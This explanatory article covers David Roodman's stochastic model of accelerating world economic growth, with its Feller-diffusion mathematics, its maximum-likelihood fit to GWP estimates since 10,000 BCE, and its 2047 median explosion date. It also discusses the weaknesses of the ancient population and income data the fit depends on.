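# David Roodman's stochastic model of accelerating world economic growth and how it was fitted to history

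## Why add randomness to a model of accelerating growth?

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year, measured here in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. Its growth has accelerated since 10,000 BCE. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years, whereas GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built a mathematical model of that acceleration in which output tends to grow faster as it gets larger but is also subject to random shocks. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fitted the model to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. When extrapolated, the model has output becoming infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen, but he takes it as a sign that the world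 economy is less stable over the long run than it has seemed over the last two centuries.

The model began as a check on the common expectation that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. One reason for that expectation is that population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. Another is that American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and faster growth elsewhere looks like catching up, which ends, as it did in Japan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called reasoning from such particulars an inside view. They found that forecasts improve when people add an outside view, which starts from how often similar things have happened before. Roodman therefore looked for base rates in how the world economy's growth rate has tended to change when the economy was a given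 size. He wanted these to supplement the inside view because climate change, nuclear winter, an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence could each push the economy off its present course.

The work exists in several versions. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), published on 15 June 2020, explained it to general readers, mostly in graphs, and linked to a draft of the technical paper for comment. One 2020 version of the paper's abstract focused on natural resources, whose depletion can turn an explosion into a collapse. In May 2026 Roodman posted the paper to arXiv under the same title, with an abstract about inside and outside views instead. The median explosion year is 2047 in both. The posted paper is still dated June 2020 and its data still end in 2019, so it does not take later growth into account.

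### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Money in an account with a fixed interest rate grows exponentially. The balance gets bigger, the percentage stays put, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. Hyperbolic growth, also known as superexponential growth, is growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing. The simplest equation for it is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy, dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The exponent B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with output. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the economy's size, and growth is exponential at the rate s.

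If B = 1, s = 0.01 and the starting size is 1, the economy grows at 1% a year at first, at 2% when its size reaches 2 and at 4% when it reaches 4. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Infinitely many doublings take a total of 100 years, so the economy becomes infinitely large in year 100. An economy growing at a steady 1% would have reached a size of about 2.7 by then.

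The general solution comes from tracking x = y^(−B) in place of y. As y grows, x shrinks, and the equation makes it shrink in a straight line, by sB every year. Writing y0 for the starting size, this gives

y(t) = (y0^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

When the expression in brackets reaches zero, y is infinite. This happens at t = y0^(−B)/(sB), which is year 100 for the toy economy. The explosion is this event, in which the model's output reaches infinity in finite time.

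Output explodes in finite time for any positive B, not only for B = 1. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the toy economy, cutting B to 0.5 delays the explosion from year 100 to year 200. The forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* mostly tested whether growth is proportional to output, the case of B = 1. Roodman replied in a comment that the answer to the title's question depends on whether B is above zero.

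Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line when output is plotted against the number of years left until the explosion, with both axes logarithmic. When Roodman plotted GWP this way, counting down to 2047, the points fell close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appeared as small deviations from it. Some of this straightness is built in, because the 2047 date came from his fitted model. He then extended the line, which gives a GWP of $500 trillion in 2037, ten times the 2007 level. It reaches $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later.

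### From a population doomsday to a regression

Others had met this paradox long before. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that humans might be an exception to biologists' usual assumption that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. People communicate and can band together against nature, they reasoned, so a larger population could be more productive. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbolic curve by least squares, which means choosing the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. Their exponent corresponds to a B of about 1.01, and the curve typically missed the data by about 7%. It reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years.

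The date 2026.87 is Friday 13 November 2026, which is also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date was a joke. That day has now passed, with world population a little over 8 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, thinks the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. After that it increasingly overestimated population, giving about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, because it did not account for families choosing to have fewer children. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Yakovenko, reanalyzes population growth with data to 2023. It finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, after a long period in which population grew exponentially at first and then gradually faster.

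Roodman acknowledges that the quick failure of such a grand projection should make anyone humble about the next one. He modeled output rather than population partly because he thinks output is a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. Output growth had also slowed less than population growth, which peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time he wrote.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gave an economic reason for the curve. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. If population also rises to whatever level technology can support, as Malthus assumed, its growth rate should be proportional to its size, which is the case B = 1.

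Kremer also changed the statistical method. Von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a curve relating population to date. Kremer took each pair of neighbouring population estimates, going back to one million BCE, and tested how well the population at the start of the interval explained the average growth rate over it. After a plague, a curve fitted to dates predicts that population will be back on its earlier path by the next estimate, whereas Kremer's regression predicts growth from the reduced population. The fit that Roodman cites stops at 1960, before the worldwide fall in fertility, and gives an estimate for B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. Kremer's three other fits, which differ in their end date and in the weight they give to long intervals, give estimates from 0.91 to 1.43. He advised readers to treat the estimates with caution.

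### What least squares leaves out

Kremer estimated B by nonlinear least squares, which picks the parameter values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between a curved formula and the data. He treated each gap as an independent random error, with one error added to the growth in each interval, and used the same formula for intervals of any length. Roodman objects that the formula cannot hold for two different lengths at once.

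When an economy's growth rate depends on its size, a shock also changes its later growth. Suppose that over each five-year period an economy grows by 5% times its size at the start, plus a shock. From size 4, with no shocks, it grows by 20% to 4.8, then by 24% to 5.95. The ten-year version of the formula holds growth at its opening rate for the whole decade and arrives at 5.76. Now suppose a shock of ten percentage points hits in the first five years only. After a good shock the economy reaches 5.2, then grows by 26% to 6.55. After a bad one it reaches 4.4, then grows by 22% to 5.37. The good shock raised the final size by 0.60, while the bad one lowered it by 0.58. This slight asymmetry compounds, and over thousands of years it can greatly extend the upper end of the range of outcomes. A symmetrical error added at the end of the decade would miss this effect. Roodman worries that least squares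 attaches thin-tailed errors, which make extreme outcomes very rare, to a process that in truth has fat tails. The tails matter most when the question is when, or whether, an economy takes off.

Kremer had recognized part of the problem. When he used only equal intervals of roughly 200 years, the estimated effect of population on growth was about twice as large as in his main regressions, which he attributed to growth speeding up within a long interval. He also noted in his footnotes that a shock in one period affects growth in the next, and that an explicitly random model would bring further complications.

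Roodman's work starts from those complications, which matter more for him because his GWP observations are so unevenly spaced. The first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. To handle this, he lets shocks arrive at every instant, so the range of outcomes over any interval, from a day to a millennium, follows from compounding a single rule. Economists use the same mathematics, called stochastic calculus, to price stock options. In simulated histories, estimates of B made this way also scatter less than least-squares estimates.

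Randomness also makes it possible to compare models statistically, as Roodman explained in his comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, can be said to fit history if an error term absorbs every discrepancy. One has to specify how the errors behave before one can say that the data are more probable under one model than under another. But he also wrote that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal argument.

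He also hoped that random shocks would make the paradox of infinity less severe, because explosion would be possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model, however, explosion was still almost inevitable.

### One equation for a whole economy

Roodman admits that a model in which GWP alone determines the growth of GWP is a radical caricature. Economists usually work with several inputs. In the model that Robert Solow made standard in the 1950s, part of each year's output is reinvested in capital, while labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the economist assumes. Adding capital alone brings diminishing returns, so in the long run the economy can grow only as fast as labour and technology allow, and its growth settles at a constant rate because theirs is assumed to be constant. The economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the natural source of that steadiness. Roodman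 answers that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, with no matching slowdown in the growth of output per person.

Growth accelerates when output feeds every input, including technology. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, producing one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each stock. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Investment then quadruples too, so over the next generation each stock grows from 2 to 6 and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Output is always the square of the size of each stock. Each stock's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the growth rate of output is proportional to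 the square root of output, as in the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.5.

Real inputs would not grow in step like this, but Roodman shows that the difference matters less and less as an explosion approaches. Every input's growth depends on the others, so when one approaches infinity, the rest must explode or collapse at the same moment. The mix of inputs that reinforces itself most strongly comes to dominate, and each exploding input then follows a single-variable hyperbolic equation with the same exponent. This exponent is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records how each input affects the growth of the others. Output also follows a hyperbolic equation, with a smaller exponent.

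Growth can tend to explode even if ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman measures that difficulty with an exponent that is zero when past advances have no effect on the productivity of further investment in technology, and negative when each advance makes the next one harder. In his illustrative economy, growth still tends to explode as long as the exponent stays above −9. He adapted a pessimistic calculation by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, using American data for 1930 to 2015, and got about −3.

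All of this supports using a single equation for an economy close to exploding, but for most of the historical record the economy was not close to exploding. For thousands of years, income per person barely changed because population grew to absorb the gains. A model needs at least two interacting variables to reproduce that stagnation. Roodman lists this among the drawbacks of his model, which may be unable to produce both the long stagnation and the recent takeoff.

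Nobody can tell when the fuller, many-input model will take off without running it. Roodman ran it twice from primitive starting points, with population equal in both and the other inputs about a third of one percent higher in one than in the other. The better-endowed economy stagnated for a very long time and then grew explosively around 1800, while the other decayed. A single equation with shocks can imitate some of that unpredictability, and unlike the many-input model, it can be fitted to 12,000 years of data.

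## How does the model let growth stall, surge or explode?

The hyperbolic equation has one force in it, which makes a bigger economy grow faster. Roodman's model adds wear and luck:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σY^(1+B/2)dW

Y is GWP in billions of dollars, and dY is its change over an instant, dt. A process like this is a diffusion. It moves continuously, and its movement in every instant has a predictable part, the drift, and a random part, the shocks. The drift consists of the terms multiplied by dt.

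The first drift term, sY^(1+B), is the hyperbolic equation again. Roodman interprets it as society reinvesting a share of its output in the sources of its productivity. The second term, δY, is depreciation when δ is negative. It removes the same percentage each year, however large the economy is. A positive δ would instead add a fixed percentage each year.

In the last term, dW is one step of a Wiener process, a continuous random walk. Its steps are independent and as likely to go up as down, so they partly cancel. After T years the walk has typically strayed √T from its start, so a hundred years of shocks add up to only ten times one year's worth. The constant σ sets the size of the shocks, and the power 1+B/2 sets how they scale with the economy. Y^(1+B/2) is the geometric mean of Y and Y^(1+B), the two powers of output in the drift. Roodman chose it because it makes the equation solvable,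 not because of any evidence about how wars or plagues scale with output.

Dividing by Y gives the growth rate:

dY/Y = (sY^B + δ)dt + σY^(B/2)dW

When B is positive, reinvestment adds more to the growth rate as the economy gets larger, in proportion to Y^B, while depreciation's contribution stays the same. Shocks to the growth rate also get larger, but only in proportion to the square root of Y^B. If B is 0, none of these terms depends on the economy's size, and the equation becomes geometric Brownian motion, the textbook model of a stock price.

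### A thousand years of luck

Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 observations between 10,000 BCE and 2019, roughly one per decade after 1950. Its parameter values are s = 0.000147, B = 0.552, δ = −0.0000337 and σ = 0.00457. Roodman puts GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, or 4 million people each living on $400 a year.

In an economy of that size, reinvestment adds about 0.019% a year and depreciation takes away about 0.003%, so the drift is about 0.016% a year. With drift alone, output would take roughly 3,500 years to double. The typical shock over a year is about 0.5%, more than thirty times the drift. Over a century, the drift adds up to 1.6% and the typical shock to 5%. The two become about equal only over a millennium, at 16% each.

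Bad luck can stall growth. Suppose that one economy's luck over its first thousand years is one standard deviation better than average, and another's is one standard deviation worse. The lucky economy gains 16% from drift and another 16% from shocks, and ends the millennium about a third larger. In the unlucky one, the shocks cancel the drift, and output ends where it began. About one economy in six would do that badly or worse.

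The lucky economy also grows faster from then on, because it is larger. Its drift is now about 0.019% a year, while the unlucky economy's is still 0.016%. This small difference compounds, so if no more shocks hit either economy, the lucky one explodes more than 1,500 years before the other.

Stalls get shorter as the economy grows, because drift rises faster with size than shocks do. Drift takes about 1,100 years to catch up with the typical shock at the output of 10,000 BCE, about 90 years at the output of 1 CE, and about two years at the output of 2019. Under the fitted equation, a small economy can therefore stall for many centuries, while a large one almost always surges.

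A small enough economy can also shrink. Without shocks, the preferred fit has a tipping point at an output of $69 million, enough to keep about 170,000 people at subsistence. Below it, depreciation outweighs reinvestment and output decays toward zero, while above it output grows until it explodes. The estimate of this tipping point is very uncertain, with a standard error six times its size. With shocks, an economy can cross the tipping point in either direction, so it can explode or decay from any starting size. But at a starting output of $1.6 billion, the fitted chance of never exploding is only about one in six billion.

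To simulate a history, a computer starts with a world economy of $1.6 billion and moves forward in short time steps. At each step it adds the drift and a random draw for the shock, then recalculates both for the economy's new size. Each simulated history is called a rollout. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman plotted twenty of them. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE. He thinks of the downturns as "statistical Black Deaths", and imagines that in the early explosion someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and the breakthroughs snowballed. These stories only illustrate the curves, since the equation has no term for inventions or plagues. Its paths never jump, so even a catastrophe has to be a run of many small bad draws.

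### Turning infinity into zero

Rollouts give only approximate probabilities, and infinite output is awkward to calculate with. Roodman avoids both problems by tracking X = Y^(−B) instead of output, Y. The same substitution solves the hyperbolic equation without shocks. When B is positive, X falls as output rises and reaches zero when output reaches infinity.

With shocks, the substitution needs an extra correction. If B = 1, then X = 1/Y. Suppose an economy of size Y = 1 is equally likely to move to 1.1 or 0.9. The average of Y is still 1, but X becomes either 1/1.1, about 0.909, or 1/0.9, about 1.111. The shock raises the average of X by about 1% because the graph of 1/Y is curved.

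Itô's rule, named after the mathematician Kiyosi Itô, keeps track of this effect. If X = f(Y), then

dX = f′(Y)dY + ½f″(Y)(dY)²

Here f′ is the slope of f and f″ is its curvature. Ordinary calculus drops the last term because a smooth change over a tiny interval dt is about as small as dt, so its square is negligible. A random step is much bigger, typically √dt, so its square is about dt and can't be ignored. The calculation therefore replaces (dW)² with dt and sets every other product of small quantities to zero. For Roodman's equation, this gives (dY)² = σ²Y^(2+B)dt.

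When f(Y) = Y^(−B), the slope is −BY^(−B−1) and the curvature is B(B+1)Y^(−B−2). Each part of the original equation then turns into something simpler:

- Reinvestment: −BY^(−B−1) × sY^(1+B) = −Bs, a constant.
- Depreciation: −BY^(−B−1) × δY = −BδX.
- Curvature: ½B(B+1)Y^(−B−2) × σ²Y^(2+B) = σ²B(B+1)/2, another constant.
- Shocks: −BY^(−B−1) × σY^(1+B/2) = −σB√X. The minus sign makes no difference, because the shocks are symmetrical.

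The powers of Y cancel in the curvature term only because the shocks scale as Y^(1+B/2), which is why Roodman needed the geometric mean. Collecting the pieces gives

dX = (bX + c)dt + √(2aX)dW

with a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2.

This is the Feller diffusion, whose probability distribution at any later time has a known formula. The mathematician William Feller studied it in 1951, and it later became known in finance as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross (CIR) model of interest rates. In that model b is negative and c is positive, so the drift keeps pulling the interest rate back toward a normal level. In Roodman's preferred fit b is positive and c is negative, so the drift pushes X away from its balance point, either down to zero, where output explodes, or up without limit as output decays.

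### When can output reach infinity?

X can reach zero only if c is less than a. Roodman shows that rescaling X and letting time run at a varying rate removes the bX term. If 2c/a is a positive whole number, the rescaled X behaves like the squared distance between a random walker and a fixed point in a space with 2c/a dimensions. On a line, the walker is certain to reach that point eventually. On a plane, the walker gets arbitrarily close but never reaches it. In three or more dimensions, the walker never reaches it and eventually wanders off for good. The mathematics extends to fractional and negative numbers of dimensions, where X can likewise reach zero only if 2c/a is less than two.

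Substituting the definitions of a and c gives

−Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2 < σ²B²/2

The σ²B²/2 on the right cancels against part of the left side, leaving −Bs + σ²B/2 < 0. For positive B, this means s > σ²/2, so explosion is impossible if s is at most σ²/2, no matter how large B is. In the preferred fit, σ²/2 is about 0.0000104, and s is about 14 times as large.

The condition also makes economic sense. An economy that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends up at 99% of its original size, although its average growth rate was zero. Volatility drags down typical growth by about half the variance of the shocks. In Roodman's model that variance is σ²Y^B a year, so the typical growth rate of output is

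(s − σ²/2)Y^B + δ

Reinvestment and the drag from volatility both rise in proportion to Y^B, so the larger of the two stays larger as the economy grows. If the drag is larger, typical growth slows as the economy gets bigger, even though average growth speeds up. The average then depends on a few very lucky paths, and even those never reach infinity.

In the preferred fit, the drag cancels only about 7% of reinvestment, but that still matters over ten thousand years. Without the shocks, the fitted equation starting from $1.6 billion explodes in the fifth century CE, whereas with them the median explosion date is 1527.

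The formula for the Feller diffusion also gives the chance that output has not exploded after t years:

P(no explosion by t) = F(X0/(aτ)), where τ = (1 − e^(−bt))/b

X0 is the starting value of X, and F is the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, with shape parameter 1 − c/a. With the preferred fit's values, less than 1% of histories that start in 10,000 BCE explode by 3000 BCE, so the early explosion among Roodman's twenty rollouts was a rare outcome. About 14% have not exploded by 5000 CE. When there is depreciation, τ levels off at 1/b over time, so there is always some chance that a history never explodes. If δ were zero or positive, τ would grow without limit, and every history would eventually explode.

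### What happens at the boundary

The formula for the chance of explosion assumes that X = 0 is an absorbing boundary, meaning that a path that reaches it stays there. A reflecting boundary would send the path straight back up. The equation for X doesn't always determine which happens, so a modeler may have to choose.

At X = 0 both bX and the shock term vanish, and only c can move the path. If c is zero or negative, nothing can push X back up, so the boundary has to absorb. If c is positive but less than a, X can reach zero and can also leave it, and both kinds of boundary give valid solutions. For positive B, the possibilities are:

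| Reinvestment rate s | Size of c | What output can do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to σ²/2 | a or more | Never reach infinity |
| Between σ²/2 and (1+B)σ²/2 | Between 0 and a | Reach infinity, then either stay or return |
| (1+B)σ²/2 or more | 0 or less | Reach infinity and stay |

The preferred fit falls well inside the bottom row, which starts where s is about 1.55 times σ²/2. In the fit, s is 14 times σ²/2. Reflection is impossible in that row, so any explosion in the fitted model is permanent.

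The boundary at X = 0 is easier to picture when B is negative, because it then corresponds to zero output. Roodman suggests that absorption there could represent the permanent collapse of civilization, and reflection a recovery. When B is positive, the boundary is at infinite output, and reflection would mean that output becomes infinite and is finite again an instant later, which is hard to interpret for an economy. Roodman prefers to interpret it in terms of probabilities. Output has some chance of staying infinite if the boundary is absorbing, but none if it is reflecting.

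A sticky boundary is intermediate between an absorbing one and a reflecting one. A path that reaches it eventually leaves, but first returns so often that its visits, each lasting only an instant, add up to a positive amount of time. Feller knew that infinitely many solutions exist when c is between 0 and a, but he did not write them down. Peskir and Roodman (2023), in *Sticky Feller diffusions*, derived a formula for the probability distribution in the sticky case. It reduces to Feller's solution for an absorbing boundary when stickiness is infinite, and to Molchanov's earlier solution for instant reflection when stickiness is zero.

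The same mathematics is useful outside economics. Shardlow (2026), in *Sticky CIR Process with Potential*, uses a sticky boundary in a statistical method that needs some quantities to be exactly zero part of the time. A process that can't reach zero would only make them small, and an absorbing one would keep them at zero permanently. Shardlow's boundary has a single parameter, and it becomes absorbing as that parameter approaches zero and instantly reflecting as it approaches infinity.

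Roodman thought sticky boundaries might be relevant to human history, for instance in combination with a chance that a path ends altogether while at the boundary. They turned out not to matter for his fits. A sticky boundary requires c/a to be between 0 and 1, and in the preferred fit c/a is about −23.

### The price of a solvable equation

Roodman chose a shock term that suits the mathematics, so he can use a known formula, rather than simulations, to calculate how probable each observation is given the one before. This choice also guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution up to the boundary. Standard proofs of this don't apply when B is positive, because they assume that an equation's terms don't get steeper without limit, and Y^(1+B) does. However, existing theory covers the Feller diffusion, and its solution carries over to output.

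A drawback is that B determines both how strongly growth accelerates as output rises and how quickly the shocks grow. In the preferred fit, reinvestment's contribution to the growth rate rises about 375-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019. Typical shocks then have to rise by the square root of that, about 19-fold, from 0.5% to 10% a year, whether or not the modern economy is really that volatile. Changing σ would scale all the shocks equally and leave their ratio the same.

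The model can't describe an economy whose growth accelerates while its percentage swings get smaller. Roodman acknowledges that this inflexibility may lead the model to misjudge how much randomness there has been in economic history. A separate exponent for the shocks would fix the problem, but the substitution would no longer produce a Feller diffusion, and the model would lose its convenient formula.

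## How was the model fitted, and what did it find?

### Building a series back to 10,000 BCE

Roodman calculated most of his GWP series by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. The population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Most of the later population figures and most of the income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison's income estimates start in 1 CE, at $467 per person a year. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman used Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, $400.

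To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that the logarithm of income per person rose in fixed proportion to the logarithm of population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population grew 42-fold and income rose by 17%. About two-thirds of population's logarithmic increase had happened by 1000 BCE, so Roodman assumed the same for income, which put it at $444. Multiplying by 50 million people gives a GWP of $22.2 billion. The rule can be wrong over shorter periods. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

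Roodman gives less weight to less reliable figures. HYDE, a database of past population and land use, lists margins of error of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700 and 1% from 2000 on. Roodman weights each observation by 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the margin of error as a fraction. The weight is a third for the earliest observations, about 0.47 for 1 CE, 0.89 for 1700 and almost 1 today. HYDE's compilers don't state how confident they are that the true values lie within these margins.

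### Scoring each observation by the one before

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. The Feller formula makes this practical. For any trial values of s, B, δ and σ, it gives the probability density at each observation, given the one before. It starts from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to give the density at $2.02 billion in 5000 BCE, then from $2.02 billion to give the density at $2.87 billion in 4000 BCE, and so on up to 2019. The computer adds up the logarithms of these densities, each multiplied by its weight, and adjusts the parameter values until the total is as high as possible. The preferred fit uses 36 GWP figures, but only 35 have densities to include because the earliest has no previous observation. The time between two observations is one of the formula's inputs, so uneven spacing needs no correction.

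Roodman tested the method on histories simulated from his preferred fit, in which B is 0.552, so he knew the right answer. He ran each simulation until it reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. He then sampled each history at 36 points, spaced like the real data, and estimated B by maximum likelihood and by nonlinear least squares, the method Kremer had used. The maximum-likelihood estimates were right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The least-squares estimates were too high by 0.019 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.136.

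Roodman says in the main text that he simulated 10,000 paths, but in a footnote he gives the number as 1,000. He explains there that he generated 1,222 and discarded those that ended lower than they began. The larger number fits his other results better. He reports a p-value of 0.13 for the tiny average error of maximum likelihood, which is roughly what 10,000 paths would give, whereas 1,000 would give about 0.6.

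Maximum likelihood was bound to do well in this test because the simulated histories came from the same equation it assumes. Since the test takes the model as given, it can measure how much precision the method gains but can't show whether the model is right.

One reader of Roodman's blog post objected that he had only fixed a small inconsistency in how people estimate a naive model, and that this gave no new insight into whether an explosion is coming. The simulation partly supports this objection. Even with a standard deviation of 0.136, an estimate of 0.55 would be about four standard deviations above zero, so least squares would probably also have found that growth accelerates. Roodman's method gives a more precise estimate and a coherent probability distribution for the date of explosion, but it doesn't make a one-variable equation more realistic.

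### Four fits and a preference

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two start in 10,000 BCE and two start in 1 million BCE. The longer pair adds three figures based on population estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. After 1950, one version in each pair has annual data and the other has roughly one observation per decade. Standard errors are in brackets.

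| Start of data | Data after 1950 | Observations | Scale effect B | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) |
| 1 million BCE | One per decade | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE | One per decade | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last fit. He starts in 10,000 BCE partly because language probably changed how growth works. Before language, a new way of making a handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. Oddly, in the fit to the longer series with annual data, a world that starts at the output of 1 million BCE has a 98% chance of never exploding, and only one of 99 rollouts took off. Roodman notes that people can only look back on a history in which they survived, however unlikely it was.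 But he thinks the model is surely incomplete, and that the same parameter values may not hold before and after language.

Roodman dropped most of the annual data because his model assumes that the next change in output depends only on the current level, not on whether the economy has just had a boom or a slump. If output tends to return to a trend after a boom, annual data will show high output followed by slow growth. This pattern would appear only in the modern part of the series, where output is largest, so the fit would underestimate how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy.

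In the series that start in 10,000 BCE, switching from annual to decade-by-decade data moves the median explosion date from 2073 to 2047. That 26-year shift is larger than the 16-year margin Roodman gives for the preferred fit. If the model were right, the additional data should mostly have made the estimate more precise rather than moving it so far.

All four fits reject exponential growth. Roodman compared each with a restricted model in which s is zero, so that output grows at the same average rate whatever its size. In the preferred sample, the test statistic, which is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, is 61.7. If the restricted model were true, the statistic would exceed 3.8 only about one time in twenty. GWP grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and by about 3.8% a year between 1950 and 2019, and no single average rate makes both probable.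 The test only rules out one constant rate for all of history. It doesn't compare steady acceleration with a few long periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last.

Roodman also uses the estimate of B to assess whether ideas get harder to find. Under simplifying assumptions about the fuller, many-input economy, he converts B into the exponent that measures this difficulty, using the approximation 2B − 1/(2B). The preferred fit gives 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. This is close to zero, the value at which past advances make new ones neither easier nor harder. The other three fits give values from −0.31 to 0.47, so even the sign is uncertain.

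Roodman fitted the same equation to other series, although he thinks it suits them less well. For population, B is 0.558 and the median explosion year is 2175, which is probably late because birth rates have fallen. Kremer's least-squares estimate of B, from a population series starting in 1 million BCE, was almost twice as high, at 1.03. For income per person, B is 1.70 and the median explosion year is 2028. But when the fitted model is run from the income level of 10,000 BCE, the median explosion comes in 6822 BCE, so the model can't account for the thousands of years in which incomes barely rose. The fit to French income per person, which Roodman used to represent the most advanced economies, gives a B of 0.945 and has the same problem.

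### Working out 2047 by hand

By the median explosion date, half of all histories starting from 2019 have exploded, so the chance of no explosion, F(X0/(aτ)), is one half. Over a few decades τ is very nearly equal to t, the number of years since the start. The median is therefore the t at which X0/(at) equals the median of the gamma distribution. The calculation takes four steps:

- GWP in 2019 was $73,640 billion, so X0 = 73,640^(−0.552), or about 0.00206.
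- The fitted value of a is e^(−12.66), or about 0.00000318.
- The gamma distribution has a shape parameter of 23.78, which puts its median at about 23.45.
- Dividing X0 by 23.45a gives about 27.6 years.

Counting 27.6 years from 2019 gives 2047. Using the exact τ, which allows for depreciation, would delay the explosion by less than three days.

This is the formula in the paper's appendix. The main text prints Y0, the starting level of output, where X0 should be. Using Y0's value of $73,640 billion there would mean taking the logarithm of a negative number.

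In his blog post, Roodman gives the median explosion date a 95% range of ±16 years, or 2031 to 2063. This range reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, which limited data can't fix exactly. Even if the parameters were known exactly, the explosion date would be uncertain because future shocks are random. With the parameters held at their fitted values, the middle 95% of explosion dates runs from about 2038 to 2062. The two ranges are similar in width by coincidence, and a full forecast has to combine both sources of uncertainty. Neither range allows for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

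The model's estimates are much less precise for histories that start in 10,000 BCE. Their median explosion year is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Their chance of never exploding is 1 in 100 million in the blog post and 1.6 in 10 billion in the paper. This difference isn't very meaningful, since the paper's figure has a standard error of about 1 in 100 million. That figure also depends on the depreciation rate, whose standard error is almost four times the estimate.

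### How much depends on the ancient figures?

Roodman tested whether errors in the early data could explain the result. He divided every GWP figure by e^h, where h is again HYDE's margin of error. This cut the figure for 10,000 BCE by 63%, the figure for 1 CE by about half and the latest figures by 1%. B fell to 0.492 and the median explosion date moved to 2050. When he multiplied by e^h instead, which made the earliest figure 2.7 times as large, B rose to 0.616 and the date moved to 2043. B is smaller when ancient output is lower because the economy has then doubled more times since, and the same rise in the growth rate is spread over more doublings.

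Roodman also fitted the model to a series by the economist Brad De Long, who estimated early incomes from how fast population was growing rather than from how large it was. De Long's series ends in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there for comparison. Switching to De Long's figures lowers B from 0.595 to 0.517 and moves the median explosion year from 2031 to 2022. The forecast also depends heavily on recent data. Roodman's own series gives a median of 2031 when it stops in 2000 and 2047 when it continues to 2019.

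These checks change the ancient figures in fairly smooth ways. A more serious objection is that many of the figures aren't measurements. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't pulled their figures out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that their figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses, and that results based on them are unreliable. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, yet they give populations back to 400 BCE. For about a third of countries, they use the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

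Some of the guesses already depend on assumptions about growth. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for 1 CE partly because it fitted the exponential curve they believed population had followed. Guinnane cites other scholars who call this a dangerous circularity. In the figures Roodman took from them, world population roughly doubles every thousand years, from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 14 million, 27 million and 50 million, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a set of separate estimates. McEvedy and Jones also often estimated a country's population from what they thought its economy could support. Growth in Roodman's GWP series before 1500 is mostly population growth, so the series partly reflects their opinions about ancient economies.

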